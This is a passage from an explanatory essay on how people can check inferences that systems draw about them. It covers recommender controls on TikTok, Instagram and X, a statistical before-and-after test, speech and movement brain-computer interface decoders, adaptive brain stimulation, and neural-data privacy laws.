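| Topic | Button reduced the topic more than skipping did | Topic returned after skipping | Topic returned after using the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

In the other five runs, skipping worked about as well as the button. A topic counted as having returned if the account that resumed watching it got significantly more of it than the account that kept signalling disinterest. Topics returned in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and 5 of 15 after using the button.

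Such a return is not always a fault, since someone who starts watching cooking videos again may want more of them. But a person trying to stop gambling might watch one betting video in a weak moment and wish the feed had followed their earlier instruction. TikTok can't tell a change of mind from a lapse by watch time alone. The study did not test what happens when someone stops pressing the button but keeps skipping the topic.

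The accounts were more persistent than most people would be, since they marked every on-topic video they detected. A real user might also replace the unwanted topic with a new one, which the accounts did not do. Kaplan and colleagues therefore do not claim that real users would get the same results, and they stress that a statistically significant reduction can still be disappointing. After skipping, about one video in six was still about cooking.

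Users' doubts about such buttons go back at least to 2022, when Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky described YouTube's controls as ineffective in the subtitle of their Mozilla Foundation investigation, *Does This Button Work?*

### Connecting the written profile to the recommender

TikTok's "Not Interested" button lets people react to videos but doesn't show them what TikTok inferred about them. An *editable profile* is a user model written in words that the person can read and change. The computer scientist Judy Kay was an early advocate of such models, which she called "scrutable". In 2022, Filip Radlinski and colleagues proposed writing them in ordinary language for recommender systems. A later system called TEARS let people change their recommendations by editing a written summary of their tastes.

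Meta now does a version of this on Instagram and Facebook. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind Your Algorithm. A language model proposes interests from recent activity, and the system searches the user's history for events that support each one. It stores the user's additions and deletions separately, and these take precedence over later inferences until the user changes them.

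Suppose the injured runner adds "swimming". Her edit affects the feed in three places:

1. *Retrieval.* The system searches for swimming videos by keyword and by numerical similarity, and adds them to the ordinary candidates. If she has watched swimming before, it also looks for videos close to those.
2. *Ranking.* The ordinary models have little evidence that she likes swimming and might rank these videos too low to appear. The system temporarily raises their scores and can reserve a few top positions for them.
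3. *Exposure.* A counter tracks how much swimming she has seen lately. The system holds back more videos if the count is high and fetches new ones if it is low.

None of this changes the recommender's learned parameters. Her reactions to the swimming videos enter her history, and the ordinary models can learn from them later. In the simplified feed, CLEAR does not edit u directly, and u changes only as she watches.

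Guo and colleagues, who work at Meta, report that on average 79.6% of a user's newly added interests produced a matching video later the same day, among people who went on to watch more than ten videos. Some of those videos would have appeared anyway. To find out how many, the researchers removed parts of the system in turn for randomly chosen groups of users:

| Part removed | Fall in same-day delivery |
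|---|---|
| Score boosts for added interests | 8.7 points |
| Reserved top positions | 11.1 points |
| Dedicated search for matching videos | 13.7 points |
| All parts | 33.5 points |

Subtracting 33.5 from 79.6 suggests that about 46% of new interests would have produced a match without the intervention, although the two figures use slightly different definitions. A match also requires only one video, which is a low bar. For 82.6% of eligible users with an added interest, matching content made up at least 5% of recommendations, which is better evidence of a lasting effect. A separate AI model watched a sample of the videos and judged 87.2% to be on topic.

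People liked the videos that matched their requests more often than their other recommendations (11.55% against 9.90%), but skipped them slightly more and spent 10% less time on them. A company that ranks mainly by watch time may therefore have some reason to limit how much of the feed these videos take up.

The evidence on deletions is thinner, and deletion is what someone needs when an inference is wrong. Meta's existing filter blocks videos in the same cluster as the deleted interest. Guo and colleagues compared it with the same filter plus a penalty on similar videos, which would help with cases like the marathon nutrition video. With the penalty, 11.8% fewer deleted interests reappeared on the same day, and 24% fewer after 28 days. These are relative reductions, and the researchers do not report how many deleted interests reappeared in total, so the injured runner cannot tell from them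 how likely a deleted interest is to return. If 50 in 100 came back after 28 days with the filter alone, the penalty would reduce that to 38, and if 5 came back, it would reduce that to about 4.

The list users see is also incomplete, because the app displays only some of the interests that the system uses. When 393 users checked 7,261 displayed interests, they rated about 88.5% as accurate. Of those they rejected, 41% reflected things they had watched but were not interested in. Stricter evidence requirements made the list shorter. Requiring three supporting events instead of none raised the share of interests that matched a reference profile from 69.9% to 77.4%, but lowered the share of the reference profile that the list covered from 46.2% to 28.7%. In another test, only 54.4% of the events in people's histories matched any interest the system had kept. The other events can still influence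 the ordinary models, but the list has no entry for them that users could correct.

### Making the profile the recommender's only input

CLEAR puts a written layer beside the hidden user vector. Another approach makes the recommender depend on the written profile, so that any edit feeds into the ranking. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (Öncel, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, CCBR, for films, clothes and music. AI models describe each item from its trailer, photograph or sound, and a language model combines the descriptions of what a user chose into a profile. A text encoder turns the profile into a vector, which the researchers train to resemble the one an ordinary recommender would have for that user. The system uses that vector to score items.

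The profile leaves out details that help with prediction, so accuracy falls. The researchers measured accuracy with NDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when the items a user chose appear near the top of the ranking. Compared with EASE, a standard recommender, CCBR scored 6% lower for films, 16% for clothes and 28% for music. Öncel and colleagues call the loss modest, which is fair for films but hard to accept for music. CCBR is more accurate when it uses a vector based on the user's history in place of the text, but a company that chose this option for everyday use would bring back the hidden user vector.

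To test the profile, the researchers had a language model add or remove one concept at a time, such as a film genre, and counted how many of the top 20 recommendations matched that concept before and after the edit. Removing a genre from the profile clearly reduced its share of the recommendations. Adding a genre worked well for some genres and less well for others. Drama was hard to move in either direction, probably because about half of the films in the catalogue are dramas.

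The wording of a correction also mattered. Writing that the user "dislikes horror" consistently reduced horror recommendations only after the researchers had trained the system on profiles that included dislikes. A system trained only on likes may not respond properly to this wording, so its users would do better to delete the mention of horror.

A written profile can also fail to control the ranking even when the recommender reads it. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, repeated a 2024 study in which a language model predicted people's ratings from written profiles. Their main accuracy results were close to the published ones. On Amazon film reviews, for example, the typical error was 0.952 stars, compared with 0.944 in the original. They could not reproduce two of the original study's comparison methods because the published code did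 not include them, and their software library's version of a third does not predict ratings. They also corrected the original code, which had used the test data to choose between versions of the model.

Their new experiments on editing profiles gave a worse result. They changed a profile from liking romantic comedies to liking crime and mystery thrillers, then had the model rate 330 films, 110 from each of three genres. Predicted ratings rose by 0.086 stars for crime, 0.066 for action and 0.059 for romance, and the differences between genres were no larger than chance would produce. The share of crime films in the top 50 went from 28% to 30%. Changing the model's activations directly did not help either, although a probe's reading then switched completely from romance to crime.

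The cause was the way the model had learned. Its training data contained only films that people had chosen to watch and review, so it saw almost no examples of a film that didn't suit the person. It could predict most ratings well with a simple sum:

predicted rating = a(user) + b(film)

Here a is how generously the user tends to rate films, and b is how well liked the film is. If an edit raises a by 0.2, every film's predicted rating rises by 0.2 and the films stay in the same order. The profile affected the predictions mostly through a.

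The standard tests had hidden this because they ranked only films that each person had already chosen. When Mamie and van den Bergh mixed one film a user had liked with 99 the user had never reviewed, the version of the model that read film descriptions ranked the liked film no better than chance. A method trained to rank films placed it ahead of about 81% of the others, on average. Mamie and van den Bergh suggest also training the profile-based model to rank, using films the person did not choose as negative examples. They tested only a few short, invented profiles. Even so, anyone who builds an editable profile should check that edits change the order of the recommendations, because a change in the scores is little evidence that the order changed.

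### A before-and-after test

A researcher can test any of these controls from outside. The injured runner's case would need two accounts and roughly the following steps:

1. Create both accounts on the same day, on separate devices in the same place, and watch the same running videos on each for the same length of time.
2. Scroll through 200 recommended videos on each account, skipping all of them after about a second, and count those about running. If the counts are already far apart, start again.
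3. Toss a coin to choose one account and delete "running" from its interests. Leave the other alone as a control.
4. Count the running videos in the next 200 recommendations on each account, skipping as before.
5. Repeat the count a week later.

The control account is necessary because the number of running videos could fall for other reasons, such as the end of a big marathon weekend. Skipping also signals disinterest, but it affects both accounts equally. The researcher should leave advertisements and posts from followed accounts out of the count, because Instagram selects them with other systems. Someone who doesn't know which account is which should decide what counts as a running video, and include closely related topics such as marathon nutrition.

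Kaplan and colleagues judged differences with a two-proportion z-test, which works here too. If the accounts show shares p₁ and p₂ of running videos among n videos each, and p is the share for both accounts together, then

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p)/n).

They required 99% confidence, which means that z has to be above 2.58 or below −2.58. Suppose the counts are as follows:

| When | Control account | Edited account | z |
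|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the edit | 60 of 200 (30%) | 34 of 200 (17%) | 3.07 |
| A week later | 58 of 200 (29%) | 52 of 200 (26%) | 0.67 |

For the first row, p is 94/400 = 0.235, so the bottom of the formula is 0.0424 and z is 0.13/0.0424 = 3.07. A difference this large would rarely occur by chance. If the edited account had shown 40 running videos instead of 34, z would have been 2.31. A control that removes a third of the unwanted videos could therefore fail this test, and the researcher would need more videos to detect its effect.

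A week later, the gap between the accounts has shrunk from 13 points to 3, too small to tell them apart. This doesn't establish that the edit has worn off, because the 10-point change is only about 1.6 times its standard error. Testing more accounts would settle whether it has.

More accounts would also help because the z-test treats the 200 videos as independent. Feeds often show several similar videos in a row, so two identical accounts can differ by more than the test allows for. The researcher could run eight pairs of accounts, with one account edited in each pair, and count the pairs in which the edited account shows fewer running videos. If the edit did nothing, the chance of this happening in all eight pairs would be at most 1 in 256.

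If the researcher leaves both accounts idle during the week, the second count tests whether the app keeps the correction. If the researcher watches a few running videos on both accounts each day, it tests whether the correction survives the behaviour that produced the inference. Watching the videos makes the test harder and closer to how people use a feed.

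## Brain-computer interfaces: checking a decoder while using it

Someone who speaks through a brain implant has to catch a wrong word within seconds, before the listener replies to it, while the injured runner can take a week to find out whether deleting an interest worked. The implant user's words come from a *neural decoder*, the part of a brain-computer interface that turns brain signals into an intended action, word or state.

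### How a decoder arrives at a word

The speech decoder that Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) describe in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* is typical. Surgeons place arrays of 64 tiny electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, including the movements of speech. The software then works in three steps:

1. In slices of 10 or 20 milliseconds, it counts how often the voltage at each electrode crosses a threshold, which indicates that nearby neurons are firing, and measures the strength of the signal.
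2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network turns these features into probabilities for 39 speech sounds and for silence.
3. A language model combines the probabilities with statistics on which words tend to follow each other, and picks the likeliest sentence. The sentence appears on a screen, and a synthetic voice can read it aloud.

Movement decoders produce a cursor's speed and direction instead of words, and some medical devices produce only an estimate of the patient's state. To train a speech decoder, researchers ask people to say or imagine sentences shown on a screen, so the researchers know which sentence was intended in each recording. In everyday use, only the user knows which sentence was intended.

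Suppose a user in a restaurant tries to say "Bring the waiter". Her brain signals fit "waiter" twice as well as "water", but the language model gives "water" six times the probability in that sentence. Combining these gives odds of three to one for "water", so she sees "water". She can tell that the word is wrong, but not that "waiter" had a one-in-four chance. Picking it from a short list might have been quicker than repeating the sentence.

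Some brain-controlled spellers let the user choose between several of the decoder's guesses. *Towards Predictive Communication*, a 2025 review, describes systems in which the user selects a few letters and then picks the intended word from a list of suggestions, though the list takes time to read and may not contain the word.

### Decoding words that nobody meant to say

Most speech implants require people to try to speak, which is tiring for someone with severe paralysis. Kunz and colleagues tested whether an implant could decode *inner speech*, the words people say to themselves. Three of their four participants had ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, and the fourth had had a stroke. One of the men with ALS could move only his eyes.

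The other three participants used a real-time decoder for sentences they imagined saying. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the decoder's word error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the intended sentence. Two participants also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with error rates from 26% to 54%. Those rates are too high for comfortable conversation, but the participants preferred inner speech because it took less effort.

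The same finding creates a privacy problem. Inner speech produced much the same pattern of brain activity as attempted speech, but weaker. A decoder trained only on attempted speech decoded inner speech better than chance in all three people, so it might display words they meant to keep private.

Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech they had not asked for. When two participants counted coloured shapes in a grid, the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted. The decoder was restricted to number words, which is much easier than decoding free thought. The researchers then asked both participants to think about something verbal, such as a favourite film quote, or to clear their minds. The decoder produced an average of 22 words for one participant's verbal thoughts and 6 when he cleared his mind. For the other, the averages were 9 and 5. These decoders can leak fragments of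 inner speech, but most of the output was gibberish, so they can't yet produce a readable stream of thought.

One safeguard is to train the decoder on both kinds of speech, with every imagined sentence labelled as silence. This can work because an attempt to speak also shifts average brain activity in a consistent direction. If c_a is the average during attempted speech and c_i the average during inner speech, that direction is

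v = (c_a − c_i) / ‖c_a − c_i‖,

and x · v measures how far a recording x lies towards an attempt. When the researchers removed this direction from the data, a decoder still recognised words about as well, but it more often confused attempted and imagined versions. On recorded data, the new training largely silenced the decoder during inner speech and barely affected attempted speech. Kunz and colleagues have yet to test it in live use.

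This safeguard doesn't help someone who wants to communicate through inner speech. For this use, the researchers built a lock that blocks text output unless the decoder detects the imagined phrase "chitty chitty bang bang". They tested it with one participant, who imagined 40 sentences with the phrase and the same 40 without it. The system correctly produced or withheld text in 79 of the 80 trials.

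However, only 40 of those trials tested whether the lock stays shut. Even if it had held in all of them, the true failure rate could be as high as 7%, because a lock with that failure rate would still hold for 40 trials about once in 18 attempts. People say far more than 40 things to themselves in a day. The unlocked decoder also had a word error rate of 43%, with a vocabulary of only 50 words.

### Two years of corrections at home

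The participant with the 14% error rate, a man with ALS known as T15, also uses a decoder for attempted speech at home. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, report that he used it for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and kept a full-time job. An eye tracker lets him select buttons by looking at them. After each sentence, he can correct the text, rate its accuracy and decide whether a voice should play it. He rated 183,060 sentences:

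| T15's rating | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Correct immediately | 53.3% |
| Correct after he edited it | 12.9% |
| Mostly correct | 26.1% |
| Incorrect | 7.7% |

About a third of the sentences therefore kept at least one error. When he edited a sentence, he typically changed one or two words out of ten or eleven. The remaining errors are hard for anyone else to spot because the language model's output usually reads like English. T15 rated "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as mostly correct, but a listener can't tell which of those words he meant.

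The decoder did better in research sessions. When T15 silently mouthed sentences from a screen, it got 96.5% of the words right. At that rate, about 68% of average-length sentences would contain no errors if errors were independent, compared with 53% at home. Card and colleagues found that fatigue, topic, speaking rate and sentence length all affected accuracy. A newer decoder reached 99.2% on prompted sentences, but most of the home use came before it. Anyone judging such a device should therefore ask for ratings from daily life as well as laboratory scores.

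### When the user and the decoder adapt to each other

T15's ratings also train the decoder. Brain signals drift from day to day, so the system keeps updating itself with sentences he has marked as correct. If he approves a sentence that contains an error, the system treats the error as correct. He estimated that he pressed the wrong rating for less than 1% of sentences, though nobody could check this. One slip would hardly matter, but if he regularly approved sentences with "water" where he had meant "waiter", each approval would make the decoder more likely to repeat the mistake.

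Users also change how they control the device. T15 began by voicing his attempts to speak and later switched to mouthing the words silently, which was less tiring and raised his speed from about 30 to more than 50 words a minute. He first moved the cursor by imagining hand movements and later relied on what he called intuition. The user and the decoder can also both change within a single session. In *Adaptive Neural Reorganization Enables Real-Time Finger-Level Robotic Control in BCI-Naïve Stroke Survivors* (2026), nine people learned to control a robotic hand by imagining finger movements while researchers updated the decoder with data from the same day.

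Because of this mutual adjustment, a user can get into the habit of compensating for a decoder's error. Suppose a decoder sends the cursor 20 degrees to the right of where the user aims. She learns to aim 20 degrees to the left, the cursor goes where she wants, and nobody reports a fault. If an update then fixes the decoder, she will still aim left out of habit, and the cursor will go 20 degrees too far left.

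A tester would catch the "waiter" error by prompting her with sentences, because the tester knows the right answer. The same kind of test with cursor targets would miss the aiming habit, since she hits the targets. To find it, the tester would have to ask what she does to hit them, or compare the current decoder with an earlier one on the same recordings.

### Undoing, confirming and detecting errors

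Many brain-controlled devices have an undo command. *Streamlining cVEP Paradigms* (2025) describes a speller that detects which of four flickering boxes the user is looking at. Three boxes contain letters and the fourth is labeled "UNDO".

The undo command goes through the same decoder as the letters, so it can fail too. Suppose the decoder gets each selection right with probability p and the user notices every error. A correct selection moves her one step forward, by adding a right letter or removing a wrong one, and an error moves her one step back. Her average progress per selection is

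p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

so each correct letter takes 1/(2p − 1) selections on average. That is 1.25 selections if the decoder is 90% accurate and 5 if it is 60% accurate. At 50%, she makes no progress at all. T15 avoids this problem because he corrects his sentences with his eyes, which do not depend on the speech decoder.

The brain's reaction to a mistake can provide another check. When people see a device do something they did not intend, electrodes on the scalp can often pick up a characteristic response, called an *error-related potential*, within about half a second. A second decoder can cancel the selection when it detects this response, without action from the user.

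Suppose a user makes 1,000 selections and the main decoder gets 900 right. The error detector cancels 80 of the 100 errors, but also 90 of the correct selections. That leaves 810 correct selections and 20 wrong ones, so the error rate falls from 10% to 2.4%. The user has to repeat the 170 cancelled selections, more than half of which were correct.

Whether the detector saves any effort depends on how good the main decoder is. The table gives the average number of selections per correct letter if the user undoes every error that gets through. It assumes that the detector always cancels 80% of errors and 10% of correct selections:

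| Accuracy of the main decoder | Undo only | Undo and error detector |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.50 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1.25 | 1.27 |
| 98% | 1.04 | 1.14 |

The detector greatly helps a poor decoder and slows down a very good one. At 90% it saves no effort, but it still lets fewer errors through, which matters if an error is hard to reverse. For example, a robotic arm can't undo dropping a cup, so it would have to show what it was about to do and wait for the user's reaction before letting go.

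The response suggests that something surprised the user, but it doesn't show what she wanted instead, and it won't occur if she doesn't notice the error.

A confirmation step asks the user whether each selection is correct. If the device reads her yes or no correctly 95% of the time, it accepts 855 of the 900 correct selections and 5 of the 100 errors. The error rate among accepted selections falls to 0.6%, but she has to answer 1,000 extra questions. Confirmation is worthwhile before sending an email but too burdensome after every letter.

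### When software guesses the goal

Electrodes on the scalp give a much weaker signal than implanted ones. In *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) tried to compensate with software that infers the user's goal and helps achieve it. They tested it with three people without impairments and one man paralysed from the waist down. He moved a cursor by attempting to move his left leg, his right leg or both, or by keeping still.

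The researchers first had to check that the decoder wasn't just tracking eye movements. Someone who wants to move a cursor left also looks left, and eye movements show up in scalp recordings, so a decoder could learn to follow the eyes and seem to work very well. The researchers therefore trained it on a task in which the instruction "left leg" appeared at random positions on the screen, so that gaze direction was no clue. They then tried to predict the position from the decoder's internal numbers and were right 8% of the time, no better than the 12.5% expected from guessing. Users could not have run this check themselves, because a cursor that follows their eyes would usually go where they wanted.

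In the cursor task, the copilot estimated the probability that the user wanted each target and pulled the cursor towards each one in proportion to that probability. According to the 2026 review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, participants without impairments reached targets 2.1 times as fast with the copilot, and the paralysed man 3.9 times as fast.

Most of the gain came at the end of the movement. The median time users needed to settle on a target after first touching it fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05, while the time to reach it did not fall significantly. Lee and colleagues note that the copilot inferred the right goal in every successful trial. That is almost true by definition, because a trial succeeded only if the cursor reached the right target.

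The second task used a robotic arm and a camera that located four blocks and four crosses on a table. The user steered the arm, which automatically picked up a block when it came within 2.54 cm and put it down near a cross. The paralysed man eventually moved 93% of the blocks to the right place. In a simpler version of the task, he could not complete any trials without the copilot.

The participant could easily see errors and correct them by putting a block back, but their cause was harder to see. The supplement to the published paper, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), explains that in some early trials the arm also took the direction of movement into account. The arm twice failed to put down a block at a cross he had reached, and once picked up the wrong block. He could not have known whether the decoder had misread his brain signals or the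 copilot had inferred the wrong goal. An error-related potential would not distinguish these two causes either. A developer should record the decoded movement and the copilot's contribution separately, and let the user switch the copilot off.

A copilot of this kind considers only the goals on its list. Lee and colleagues give the example of a copilot that sees a cup, infers that the user wants to drink and brings the cup to her mouth. A user who wanted to push the cup out of the way would have to fight the copilot. Lee and colleagues warn that sharing control may reduce users' autonomy and frustrate them. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* (2020) cites earlier work in which users preferred more control even though the autonomous system performed better.

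Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer at Miguel Hernández University, is more optimistic. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), he says such assistance need not take control away from the user. He also points out that the study had one patient and that its tasks did not resemble daily life. Two other people with spinal cord injuries took part for a day, but the system could not decode their attempted leg movements well enough to continue.

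### Adaptive brain stimulation

Undo buttons, confirmations and error-related potentials all require an output that the user can see, which an adaptive brain stimulator doesn't have. Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses from electrodes deep in the brain. Conventional stimulators keep the strength of the pulses constant. Adaptive ones adjust it to the patient's state, which they usually infer from beta activity, a brain rhythm that tends to be stronger when medication wears off.

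In the single-threshold mode, the device increases stimulation when beta activity rises above a set level. The dual-threshold mode uses an upper and a lower level to determine when to raise or reduce stimulation. The patient doesn't see the beta reading or the device's decision. She may notice that she feels stiff, but that could be due to her medication, poor sleep or the disease itself.

ADAPT-PD is the first large trial of a commercial adaptive stimulator in patients' homes, according to the 2026 review *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*. Sixty-eight people with established stimulators entered the trial. Thirty took part in a randomised comparison of the device's two adaptive modes without knowing which one was on, and 40 continued for about ten months. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (2026) reports clinically meaningful benefits,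 but patients knew whether they were receiving adaptive or continuous stimulation, so their expectations may have contributed. In some earlier studies adaptive stimulation controlled movement better than continuous stimulation, and in others only about as well.

*Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (2025) shows how much individuals differ. Eight patients answered questionnaires at home during two weeks of each kind of stimulation. Overall wellbeing improved for the group, but only three patients improved significantly in individual analyses. Six chose to stay on adaptive stimulation. The patients knew which mode was on. The study reports that interference in the recordings sometimes made the device adapt wrongly, which a patient could not directly detect.

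Questionnaires like these are probably the best check a patient can provide. They measure whether she feels well, not whether the device inferred her state correctly. A clinician can, however, compare them with the device's log. If the log repeatedly shows high beta activity when she reports feeling fine, the clinician should look for interference or change the threshold. With her consent, the clinician could also switch modes without telling her when, to reduce the influence of her expectations.

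In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (2020), researchers acknowledged that both they and their patients might fail to notice when a device began to stimulate inappropriately. Some thought patients should be able to reject an upcoming change. That could work for slow adjustments, but the single-threshold mode responds to bursts of beta activity that last little more than half a second, too short for anyone to approve each response. Patients could more realistically help set the range within which the device may act.

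Not all patients want more control. In *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation* (2021), 52 people with Parkinson's disease were interviewed before surgery and three and six months after it. Over time, they wanted less control over the stimulator and felt more in control of their lives. The study covered deep brain stimulation in general, so it does not show that patients would accept adjustments they cannot see. A patient may also stop wanting control because the treatment works, which is little evidence of whether she would notice if it stopped working.

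A stimulator that acted on an inferred mood would be even harder to check, for the same reasons that it is hard to check software that infers emotions from faces and voices.

### Who is responsible for a decoded sentence?

If T15's decoder produces an insult he did not intend, he can read it on the screen and decide not to play it. If he plays it after reading it, he is responsible for it, much as people are responsible for a message they send after checking autocorrect's changes.

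This reasoning fails if the user had no chance to check. T15's screen shows words while he is still trying to speak, so someone beside him could read the insult before he rejects it. Some newer implants produce a voice as the person attempts each word, so the user and the listener hear an error at the same time. It would be unfair to hold the user responsible for such words, and a listener who knows how the device works should ask whether the user meant them before taking offence.

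If the user is consenting to surgery or changing a will, the doctor or lawyer should ask for confirmation through a channel that does not depend on the decoder. The man in Kunz and colleagues' study who could move only his eyes could still confirm this way, but someone who has lost even eye movements could not. Asking the same question several times, worded so that the answer is sometimes yes and sometimes no, would catch random errors but not a consistent one.

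The developer shares responsibility because the software helps choose the words. T15's system uses a large language model to rank candidate sentences and has a profanity filter that he can turn off. If he couldn't, the developer would be deciding what he may say.

A log of the rejected candidates could help settle a dispute. If the decoder ranked "waiter" just below "water", a user who says she meant "waiter" is probably telling the truth. But the log would also contain sentences she never chose to say. T15 can turn on a privacy mode that saves no data, which keeps such sentences out of a log but also leaves no evidence if someone later questions what he meant.

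### Do neural data laws cover inferences?

Neural data laws began with brain recordings, and they differ in how far they cover inferences about the person. The broadest measure is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its member states adopted on 12 November 2025, though it is not legally binding (Inside Privacy, *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*). It includes protections for neural data and for information that could reveal mental states, according to the Canada, Germany and UK National Commissions for UNESCO (2026). It could therefore apply to an inference about mood whether the data came from a brain implant or a heart-rate monitor.

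American state laws are binding but narrower. California and Colorado both added neural data to their consumer privacy laws in 2024. California's definition covers information obtained by measuring the activity of the central or peripheral nervous system, and excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. A decoded word plausibly qualifies, because the device produced it by measuring brain activity. An inference that a headset user is anxious might also qualify if it came from her brain signals. The same inference drawn from her typing would not be neural data, though the state's general rules on inferences could still cover it.

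Colorado law includes neural data in biological data, which it limits to data that a company uses or intends to use to identify someone. A company that estimates customers' attention from a headset but never uses their brain signals to identify them could argue that this part of the law does not apply.

Two later laws set different limits on what they cover. Montana's, in force since October 2025, excludes data on the physical effects of brain activity, such as pupil dilation. Connecticut's, in force since July 2026, covers only data from the central nervous system, so it would not cover nerve signals that a wristband reads in the arm. Consumer laws of this kind generally exempt clinical research, so T15 and the other trial participants have to rely mainly on their consent agreements and on medical research rules.

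Chile went further in 2021 by amending its constitution to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In August 2023, its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American maker of brain-recording headsets, to delete the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought one. The constitution's wording could cover inferences, but the case was about stored recordings, and the court did not have to decide what Emotiv could infer from them. If a company has already used someone's recordings to train a decoder, deleting them does not remove what the decoder learned.

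## Having someone else inspect: auditors, regulators and donated data

A customer such as Girardi can get a court to order a deletion, but he can't look inside the company's software to see what it still holds about him. An outside inspector sometimes can. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, allows the European Commission to order the largest platforms to give it access to their databases and algorithms and explain how they work. This access can include trade secrets and the numbers that represent each user.

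An inspector can also compare people, which is how Priyanshu and colleagues found a price gap that no single traveller could have seen.

But an inspector usually can't tell whether an inference is true of a particular person. If a feed treats 30,000 people as conservatives, an auditor may be able to show that most of them follow conservative politicians. One of the 30,000 may be a journalist who follows those politicians for work, and the auditor would have to find that out by asking her.

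### A left-right axis inside X's recommender

*Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) is one of the most detailed outside inspections of a working recommender. The study relied on *data donation*, in which people give researchers copies of their own platform data. Between January 2023 and May 2024, 682 volunteers in France used a browser plug-in that recorded the accounts X suggested to them under "Who to follow", collecting 2,549,008 suggestions. Their only compensation was an analysis of the political diversity of their own feeds. The researchers kept the accounts that X had suggested to at least two volunteers, for a total of 26,509 accounts including the volunteers' own.

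X represents each account as a list of 256 numbers and has published the formula that compares them:

score = (φ_s + φ_r) · φ_t

Here φ_s is the list for the person who receives the suggestion, φ_t is the list for the account X might suggest, and φ_r is a list for the type of link, such as "follows". X has not published the lists themselves, so the researchers estimated them by starting with random numbers and adjusting them until the formula gave high scores to real suggestions and real follows, and low scores to pairs with no recorded link.

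They tested the model on suggestions they had held back, mixed with 100 friends of friends whom X had not suggested. The model's top-ranked account was a real suggestion 72.5% of the time. The model therefore imitates X's system fairly well, though its numbers are not X's own.

The researchers looked for politics in the 256-dimensional space using an existing dataset with estimated left-right positions for 8,249 of the accounts (31%). The dataset's creators had inferred these positions from the members of parliament each account followed, and had set the scale using experts' ratings of the parties. The researchers searched the space for the direction w along which the accounts' positions, φ · w, best matched the estimates, and found a correlation of 0.887. A search over 256 numbers will always find some match by chance, but when the researchers shuffled the estimates, the correlation exceeded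 0.19 only about once in 100 tries.

The direction might have reflected age or gender rather than politics, so the researchers estimated each account holder's age and gender from profile photos, names and biographies, and found the best direction for each attribute. The correlations were 0.562 for age and 0.384 for gender, much lower than for politics. Accounts' positions along the left-right direction correlated only weakly with those along the age direction (0.172) and the gender direction (−0.275). Age and gender therefore can't explain most of the result. The researchers say the same of socio-demographic attributes in general, but their controls don't support so broad a claim because they did not include income or region.

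A more serious concern is that the political estimates and much of the reconstruction both come from who follows whom, so they would match to some extent even if X's suggestions had nothing to do with politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti acknowledge that their reconstruction depends heavily on follows, but reply that X's own system learns from follows too, along with likes and shares, so it should be able to learn at least as much. That is a reasonable argument that X's recommender contains such an axis, but 0.887 doesn't measure how accurately X has inferred what people would say about their own politics.

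Even at face value, 0.887 leaves many individual errors. By the formula used earlier for faces, someone the axis places left of the median would have about an 85% chance of being left of the median on the political scale, so about one person in seven would be on the wrong side.

The exact positions also depend on who donates. The volunteers who answered a survey were mostly left-leaning men over 35, and the plug-in recorded only what they saw in a desktop browser. When the researchers repeated the reconstruction with the same data, the new positions explained about 85% of the variation in the original ones. When they used data only from volunteers over 35, the new positions explained 55%.

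### What removing the axis did

The researchers then removed the axis from every account's list. They used the same subtraction that Yan and colleagues applied to a language model's activations, but with α = 1, which deletes the signal without reversing it. Suppose a user's position on the axis is −2. An account at −3 gains (−2) × (−3) = 6 points from the axis, and an account at 3 loses 6. After the edit, both get 0 points from the axis, and their ranking depends on the rest of their scores. Since several directions can carry the same information, the researchers repeated the search and the removal until no significant correlation with the estimates remained.

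The researchers generated 50 suggestions for each account from the original lists and 50 from the lists with the left-right axis removed. Removing the axis increased the political spread of the suggested accounts by about half a standard deviation. The topics those accounts posted about hardly changed, with a similarity of 0.948 out of 1, and the accounts matched the user's interest in news just as well. Removing the left-right axis also changed the suggestions more than removing any other attribute they tried, so it had been influencing the results.

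Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that relevance fell only marginally. But by another of their measures, the edited lists contained 20.6% less information about which suggestions X had actually made. Nobody saw the new suggestions, so it is unknown whether people would have followed the suggested accounts.

A related experiment had the opposite effect on diversity. In *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*, Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026) trained their own recommender so that they could see all of it. They used a standard method to predict which sites each of nearly 40,000 French Twitter users would share next, based on the web links those users had already shared. They gave the system no information about politics, age or gender.

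The model nevertheless learned 12 dimensions, two of which closely tracked politics. One picked out users and news sites on the right, and the other those on the left. Age and gender had little influence on any of the 12. This supports the X study's main claim with a model the researchers could inspect directly. However, everyone in the sample followed political figures, so their politics were probably easier to infer than the average user's.

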